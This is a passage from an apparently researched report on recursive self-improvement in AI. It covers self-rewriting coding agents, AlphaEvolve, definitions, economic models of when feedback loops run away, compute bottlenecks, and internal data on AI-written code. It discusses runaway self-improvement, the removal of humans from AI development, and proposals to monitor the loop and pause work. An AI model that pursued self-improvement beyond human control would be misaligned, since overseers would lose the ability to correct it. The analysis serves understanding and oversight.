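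Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had been through four rounds on this puzzle and tested it on five new problems. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver. It also did better on a graph-cutting problem (74.2% against 58.7%), an error-free version of the bit puzzle (81.7% against 59.3%) and a string puzzle (56.7% against 44.3%). On an assignment problem it was only slightly better (22.1% against 20.6%).

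The researchers say that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because GPT-4's weights and the scoring functions stayed the same throughout. The two weaker models had the same permission to rewrite the improver, but they weren't good enough to benefit from it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-rewriting to a complete coding agent. It began as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. They used two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Each iteration went as follows:

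1. A fixed search program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposed a new feature.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which created a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 benchmark tasks, then more if it did well.
5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

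After 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, which is common when an agent is chosen for its score on a small sample.

The improvements were ones a human programmer might add. Agents learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace one string without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These improvements also helped models that had played no part in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the starting agent and 59.5% in the evolved one.

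In a comparison run to test whether the changes helped later rounds, the original agent made every modification, so the agent doing the modifying never got better. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This is fairly direct evidence that a better scaffold can help an agent find further improvements to its scaffold.

The evidence is limited because the model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. The researchers also deliberately started with a simple agent, and the evolved agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent on SWE-bench. Much of the 30-point gain therefore came from catching up with existing human engineering. One run also took about two weeks.

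Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes "Hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure that modifies them. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may produce excellent ones. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. AIDE², by contrast, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

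*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects some of the reported scores. An agent called SICA, which edits its own codebase, went from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 tasks, and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on a 60-task set with a different model. We can't rank the methods by these scores, because a stronger model can raise a score as much as a better way of rewriting the scaffold.

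### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, mainly edits programs other than itself. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function to score the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve then repeatedly takes an earlier program from a database, uses Google's Gemini models to propose edits, runs and scores the edited program, and stores it for use in later prompts. The scoring function and the unmarked code never change.

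Google has applied this to its own AI development. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even a large improvement to it could shorten training only slightly.

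AlphaEvolve barely counts as a program rewriting itself. It can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, but its most important changes affect software and hardware that Google uses to build and run other systems. Those changes can still improve AlphaEvolve indirectly. Faster training helps Google produce the next Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with a better model inside it. Each round of this process requires a new training run and decisions by Google's staff.

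Some changes get a human check as well as an automatic score. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google's chip designers validated AlphaEvolve's proposal to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit in the company's AI chips. By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had gone from an experiment to a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next generation of chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

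### Weights, architecture and successors

Training changes a model's weights, so a model that produces its own training data helps change its own weights. Some systems go further. GENOME, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, mutates and combines small sets of add-on weights and keeps the successful ones. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle that improves the model and its scaffold together. All such systems need a way to judge which changes are good, usually a test score or an automatic reward. Repeatedly training on a model's own output can cause "model collapse", in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data.

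None of this resembles a programmer reading and correcting code. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to their own workings that they would need to edit themselves this way. Training can improve a model's weights without the model or its developers understanding the result.

Architecture is harder to change than weights because a set of weights fits one particular layout. Programs have searched for better network designs for years, but people choose the search method and the range of designs in advance. A substantially different architecture usually comes with a newly trained model.

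The remaining case is an AI that builds a separate successor. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (July 2026), Schlak reported that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI, told Schlak this was because people still choose which part of the code to improve and AI is not good enough at judging whether its own work is correct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company is giving AI a growing share of its development work but has no system that can design and develop its successor alone.

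Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators, told Schlak that self-improving AI had about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune knows the technical obstacles well, but he also co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to overcome them.

### How far can frozen weights go?

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (September 2026), Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin ask how much a system can gain by changing only its scaffold. They write the system as S = (W, C), where W is its frozen weights and C is its changeable scaffold, and compare it to a craftsman whose hands stay the same but who can keep improving the workshop.

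Their argument starts from a simple sum. Suppose the quality of the system's work can never exceed some ceiling B, and each round of revision adds a gain η. Then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − starting quality

A system that starts at 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.9 can gain 0.5 in total. It could gain 0.01 per round for at most 50 rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Gains can stay above a fixed minimum forever only if there is no fixed ceiling.

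The paper links the ceiling to the set of changes the system can reach. If this set stays the same, the gains level off. But suppose an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, and keeps it. The agent can now check repairs that it couldn't check before, so it can reach more changes even though its weights are the same. Gains may then hold steady, or even increase, while the scaffold keeps extending the set. The set must grow for gains to avoid levelling off, but they may level off anyway if the additions bring smaller and smaller benefits.

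The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can extend the set of reachable changes. The second is that the weights impose a ceiling, V*(W), which no scaffold can raise. If both are true, a system with frozen weights may improve a great deal but must eventually level off, and going beyond V*(W) requires new weights or a new architecture. Running several agents and picking the best answer reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

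Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested whether real agents level off, using 55 software faults and up to four rounds of work on each. The average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.029 over successive rounds with one Claude model, and from 0.097 to 0.033 with a weaker one. However, the agent stopped working on a fault once it had solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder faults. The amount of code changed also tended to fall during each of 401 real programming sessions with AI, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. Levelling off may therefore be a normal feature of editing, unrelated to a fixed set of changes.

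The authors propose a better experiment, which they didn't run. It would hold the model fixed and give it more and more scaffolding, starting with no tools and ending with the ability to write new tools and keep them. If the larger scaffolds never let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve with the smaller ones, their hypothesis would be wrong.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system's ceiling can be well above its starting point, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench with no change to its weights. Nobody can calculate this ceiling, V*(W), for a real model. So frozen weights offer some reassurance about what a system can eventually become, if the second assumption is right, but very little about how much it can improve next month.

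### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for changes at quite different levels. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who in 2007 defined self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself to do better. Anthropic's definition describes a system that develops its own successor. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls this the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" one, a compounding increase in the productivity of AI laboratories. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses RSI even for cases where humans still do almost all the work.

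The LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes easy and hard versions of the idea. In "easy RSI", AI systems replace the human researchers at a laboratory and develop other, better AI. In "hard RSI", a system changes its own design and keeps all its memories and goals. The post's example, which the author calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one kind of component throughout its network without damaging itself. One reply argued that there is a continuum, because a coding tool that helps write its own next version is already part of a loop. Another asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor.

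The author answered that a new version inherits everything, while a successor trains from scratch, and concluded that hard RSI therefore carries no danger of misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the system's goals and the intended ones. That is true only by definition. A real system that tried to redesign itself might not keep its goals, and if those goals were bad to begin with, keeping them would not make it safe.

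Another common division is between weak and strong RSI. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put nearly all current systems in the weak category, including those that rewrite their scaffolds. The division is hard to apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example. Its agents got better at modifying themselves, which suggests strong RSI, but a fixed search procedure chose among them.

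Other definitions concentrate on people. For Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, the test is whether the process still needs humans. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, distinguishes three milestones, which Cunningham also quotes. They apply to any sector of the economy, including AI research:

- **Adequacy:** AI systems could just barely keep the work going with no humans at all.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans.
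- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would make the work more productive.

These milestones show that a laboratory's independence from human staff does not determine its speed. A laboratory could reach adequacy, no longer needing its human staff, and still work much faster with them. Another might need a few people for one essential step yet advance several times as fast as before. A rule that applied once no humans were needed would cover only the first laboratory, even if the second was the more urgent concern.

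### Where is the "self"?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could improve itself without any single system needing to rewrite itself or have goals for its own future. The report, on what he called "Comprehensive AI Services", treated AI development as a collection of tasks that separate systems could do, such as proposing designs, writing code, running training and testing the results. As developers automated more of these tasks, better tools would help to build still better tools, and development would accelerate.

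Drexler's picture also affects the part of the common claim about generality. If the collection of services includes one that develops new services, the collection can eventually handle a very wide range of tasks, although each component is fairly narrow. Generality and self-improvement would then both belong to the organisation that runs the services, and an inspector who examined the programs one at a time would find neither.

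The argument shows that a company can have recursive improvement without a self-rewriting agent, but companies may still build such agents, and some researchers plainly want to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent does the work and rewrites its own code. Laboratories also now use a single general model for many of the tasks that Drexler assigned to separate services.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks "what, precisely, is the 'self'" in "self-improvement". The answer isn't obvious for AlphaEvolve. The program that runs its search may stay the same for months. Gemini writes the edits but doesn't change its own weights, and the next Gemini is a different model. The improvement from one round to the next is in Google's whole development process, including its data centres, chips and engineers.

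Salvaggio adds that each loop depends on the idea that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", a phrase he takes from a technical paper. The signal is a proof for the Gödel machine, a benchmark score for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the user's scoring function for AlphaEvolve. Programming and chip design have fairly good signals, because tests can show whether a program runs or a circuit gives the right answer. There is no comparable test for which research question deserves a year of work, and Salvaggio thinks that closed loops of AI systems will tend to repeat themselves. This is a serious obstacle to removing people from the process, but less of an obstacle to speeding it up, since people can supply the missing judgement.

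### Self-rewriting as a threshold

Several of these layers already change routinely. Agents save new prompts and skills, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on agents that evolve and on the software that runs them. Google regularly uses AI systems to improve the software and chips used for AI. Developers commonly train models on automatically graded output, but they decide when to do it and what to reward. Nobody has demonstrated a model that redesigns its own architecture in place, or a system that builds a complete, better successor without human help.

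"Can rewrite its own code" is a poor threshold unless it is defined more precisely. Taken literally, it covers the Self-Taught Optimizer but largely misses AlphaEvolve, which matters far more to the development of AI. If it means building a successor without humans, it excludes harmless experiments but gives no warning when a company automates most of the work and keeps a few people in charge.

A regulator could ask more specific questions, such as which files a system has permission to change, whether it can start a training run, what test a change must pass, and whether a person can reject the change. Engineers can usually answer these. The common claim's prediction of a runaway process depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which is much harder to establish.

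## When self-improvement speeds itself up

The usual reason for treating self-rewriting AI as a separate category is speed. If each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, a system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react. But many technologies help to improve themselves without running away. For example, engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. Economists have worked out fairly exactly what conditions make such a feedback loop run away, but they can't yet say with much confidence whether AI development meets them.

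### The feedback model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins with a standard model of innovation and a single quantity, algorithmic efficiency, or A. A doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. It rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

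Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount researchers add to A each month. It depends on the number of researchers and on A itself, because past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The model expresses each dependence as an elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, for instance, a 1% rise in the input raises Ȧ by about 0.5%.

If the elasticity of Ȧ to A is 0.4, then when A doubles, the same researchers add 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as much per month as before. Keeping A's percentage growth rate constant would take twice as much, so the rate falls by about a third. In most industries, from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more research.

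AI adds a second path. Let C stand for the capabilities of AI systems. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this core loop is the product of the elasticities along it, since a rise in A causes some percentage rise in C, which in turn causes some percentage rise in Ȧ. Adding the two paths gives the total:

total elasticity = (Ȧ to A) + (Ȧ to C) × (C to A)

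With human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed, there are three regimes:

- **Below 1:** the growth rate falls as A rises. A may keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.
- **Exactly 1:** A grows exponentially at a constant rate.
- **Above 1:** the growth rate rises with A. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

In this example, self-feedback stays at 0.4 and the elasticity of C to A is 0.8. The table varies only how much AI helps research, with the first doubling of A set at one year.

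| Elasticity of Ȧ to C | Total | Growth rate at each doubling of A | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | Falls by about 13% | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0.75 | 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0 | Stays the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.2 | Rises by about 15% | 3.5 months | Just under 6 years |

The percentages follow from the growth rate being proportional to A^(total − 1). Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or 0.87, in the first row and by 2^0.2, or 1.15, in the last.

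AI improves AI in all three rows, but the process speeds itself up only in the last. If the elasticities in that row never changed, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The formula is useful if it describes growth over a long period before some limit is reached.

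### Why Good's "unquestionably" fails

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because each system there helps to make a better one, without end, and progress still slows down. Good showed that each machine would be better than the last, but he didn't account for how long each step takes or how much it adds.

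The slowdown has two causes, diminishing returns and bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input that research needs and that cleverer AI can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including human judgement about what is worth trying, good data, and computing power for experiments and training. If one of these is essential and its supply stays fixed, each further rise in C does less for research, and the elasticity of Ȧ to C falls.

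Removing the humans doesn't settle the matter either. A laboratory with no human researchers could have a total elasticity of 0.8 and gradually slow down, while one that still relied on people for part of the work could be above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this precise with a model in which AI never takes over every research task. Progress can accelerate anyway, provided that two things improve fast enough:

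- **The share of research tasks that AI can do.** If this grows too slowly, the remaining human tasks hold everything else back, however cheap the automated ones become.
- **The amount of work AI does per unit of computing power.** If this grows too slowly, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same chips across all of them.

Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other.

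Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by another route. His "recursive reproduction number" resembles the one used for epidemics:

R = (boost that better AI gives to research × fraction of the boost that reaches the next system) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, whereas its effects die away if R is below 1. The formula does not include a level of intelligence. In its simplest version, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, so a laboratory can advance very quickly without being close to a runaway process.

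Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other. The group can be above 1 even if each laboratory on its own is below 1, because an improvement in one laboratory speeds up work in another and some of the benefit returns to the first.

### Growth spurts

Elasticities can change, so their total may be above 1 today but not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts".

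Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal resources, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the resources for that step by a factor of 100, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Another 100-fold cut saves only about 1% more. The spurt is over unless AI also learns to improve the first step. A spurt can also end because a component nears its natural limit. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

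Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors initially cost more, around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about a whole laboratory.

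A temporary acceleration could still be important, for example if A rose a thousandfold before the acceleration ended.

### A loop that needs only one skill

So far C has stood for AI capabilities in general, but the loop doesn't need all of them. Cunningham and colleagues split C in two. Narrow capabilities, C₁, are those that help to improve algorithms. Broad capabilities, C₂, are those that matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency becomes:

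(Ȧ to A) + (Ȧ to C₁) × (C₁ to A) > 1

The argument no longer depends on C₂. Systems that were superb at AI research but mediocre at running a shop or advising a patient could still improve algorithms faster and faster. Good's argument also depends only on skill at designing machines.

Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if gains in A keep carrying over to them, which may not happen. Programs can learn quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in optimising code, but skill at messier work may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect the acceleration mainly in software, mathematics and games, with progress elsewhere remaining sluggish.

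The division is less clear in practice. An AI system built only to raise benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which developers could then apply to almost anything. A regulator therefore can't assume that a system is too narrow to contribute to a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Long before there was data, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how such a loop would behave, mostly in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

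Yudkowsky pointed out that in the past, the process making the improvements had stayed much the same. Natural selection hardly changed while it produced brains, and human brains hardly changed while people built up science. An AI that rewrote itself would change the process making the improvements. He thought this should lead progress either to peter out quickly or to take off very fast, which he nicknamed "foom". Gradual improvement would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. He therefore took seriously the possibility that one project's AI would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

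Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from many separate innovations and a large stock of knowledge, with few insights powerful enough to transform everything at once. No single project could produce all of this. Developers would buy, sell and copy each other's improvements, so growth would spread through the economy as it had before. But his "Economics of the Singularity", also from 2008, observed that farming and then industry had each greatly raised the growth rate, and suggested that machine intelligence might lead to an economy that doubled every week to every month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly over whether the acceleration would happen inside one project or be shared across the economy.

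The feedback model supports part of each position. Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth from a self-contained loop requires a total elasticity of exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But change can be gradual without that coincidence. With each doubling of A, the growth rate falls by only 13% if the total is 0.8 and rises by only 15% if it is 1.2, and people could see the change coming for years. Something like foom requires a total far above 1. At 3, for example, the growth rate would quadruple with each doubling.

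Hanson's view fits Burtsev's group of laboratories, where the self-improvement loop runs through the whole industry. But acceleration could break up the group. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small lead in technical skill could become a large gap in capabilities and power. The world Hanson described could then end with one developer far ahead, particularly if the leading companies stopped sharing their methods.

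### Will computing power be the bottleneck?

Much of the current argument is about chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case for expecting acceleration. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. If AI systems supplied the research effort, each round of improvement would then make the next one faster. The first systems to automate AI development completely might produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same hardware.

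Sceptics answer that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take computing power. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025) show in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input, the returns to adding researchers alone are only about a third as large, which is too small for acceleration.

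Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the sceptics' argument as a formula that economists use for factories:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed. With K fixed at 1, the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ) as L grows without limit. The research institute Epoch AI had suggested using an estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve less than six times as fast as today. With ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 32 times as fast.

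Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, so the input assumed to be fixed can effectively grow.

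A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are really informative, and those get bigger as the models do. Forethought answers that the world's chips could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the chip supply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good point, but the chip supply was still growing quickly, so the history is a poor guide to what would happen if that growth stopped. Forethought, which calls its work a rough research note, concludes that computing power would probably not hold back the early stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year.

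Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and chips changed with relative prices. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if labour can readily make up for scarce computing power and below 1 if it can't.

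Whitfill and Wu's estimate depended on what they counted. It was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year.

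The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones, as Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The evidence so far weighs somewhat against an explosion. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale, and much of the rest from better data. But companies building ever larger models had good reason to look for methods that suited large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory, or an AI, with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods and find them.

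The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more computing power, which produces more capable AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to an infinite growth rate within six years. The model is simple, and power stations and chip factories take years to build, but the result means that a shortage of chips may delay acceleration rather than prevent it.

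### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a form that they can partly fill in with data:

return to research × (research effort to C) × (C to A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the elasticity of C to A at 6.5. This number depends on the scale used for capability, so it can't be compared with the 0.8 in the earlier example. The middle term then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 15% or so more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to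 raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15% or more.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

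Even 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on engineers' reports about their own work, and human labour is only one input to research. But AI's help has been increasing, so the latest ECI point may well be worth more than the average one. AI can also speed up a company without the loop having passed 1, and Salvaggio reports that METR believes this has happened at Anthropic.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Putting that into their formula doubles the return to research and lowers the requirement to about 7% per point. That is below the 9%, so one plausible change to one input reverses the result. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming,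 and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli uses different data and finds AI almost exactly on the borderline. For efficiency, he compares the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score with the growth in laboratory staff. The ratio is 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough, but the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. For the share of tasks that AI can do, he uses METR's measure of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

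Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of simulations, and knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

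His estimate is probably biased towards acceleration, because he leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments and assumes that AI can do any research task that is short enough. He also projects where present trends would eventually lead, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025. AI could easily be below the threshold now and still be on course to cross it.

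### Time as a bottleneck

Each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time and which equations in which everything changes smoothly leave out. If every round took six months, there would be only two a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. An explosion in the mathematical sense requires the rounds to keep getting shorter. If the first took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

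In practice, each round of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but designing and training a new model takes months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. Ord therefore expects a period of rising growth rates, then fast exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau, which could still be far above human ability.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that a larger workforce helps only if its members can work at the same time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test one change before designing the next. AI researchers will face similar limits until someone finds better ways to divide up their work. If those methods improve too slowly, automating research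 raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising.

### Can anyone tell when the loop passes 1?

Unlike "can rewrite its own code", a threshold at 1 marks a real difference in how the process behaves, but it is hard to tell when the process has crossed it. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose that companies use records they already keep to monitor how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, and cut power or pause work if that rate rises more than proportionally.

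Ord argues that no such measurement can confirm or rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on the loop's whole future course. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it may fall later. Burtsev adds that crossing 1 causes no dramatic change. Just above 1, the extra growth is so small that it looks like ordinary progress. With estimates as rough as today's, a regulator would probably learn that the loop had passed 1 only some time afterwards.

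The threshold could also miss a dangerous case. Ord imagines AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up further. The acceleration doesn't sustain itself, but a decade of progress at the human pace takes a year, and safety researchers and governments have a tenth of the time to respond.

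## How much AI development AI now does

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published internal figures on this. Both companies sell the systems they describe, so they have an interest in how the figures look, but outside researchers have examined some of the evidence and run their own tests. Some figures measure how much work AI does, others measure how good it is at research, and METR has tried to measure how much faster the resulting models improve.

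### Code and working hours

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic reports that the share was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably an undercount, because Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the other lines come from automatic tools, not people.

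The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the gain is still large. If each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal to it by mid-2026.

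Asking people how much faster they work is no more reliable. Anthropic's staff estimated the fourfold gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR (2026) thought that AI had probably started to speed developers up, but it couldn't say by how much. Cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who took part, and METR had no reliable way to time people who ran several agents at once.

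By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked, according to OpenAI data reported in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the researchers worked. The median researcher was using about $600 worth of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

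Agent hours measure how heavily OpenAI uses its agents, but not how much research it gets from them. An agent might finish a programmer's day of work in an hour, or spend that hour repeating a mistake.

### Tests of research skill

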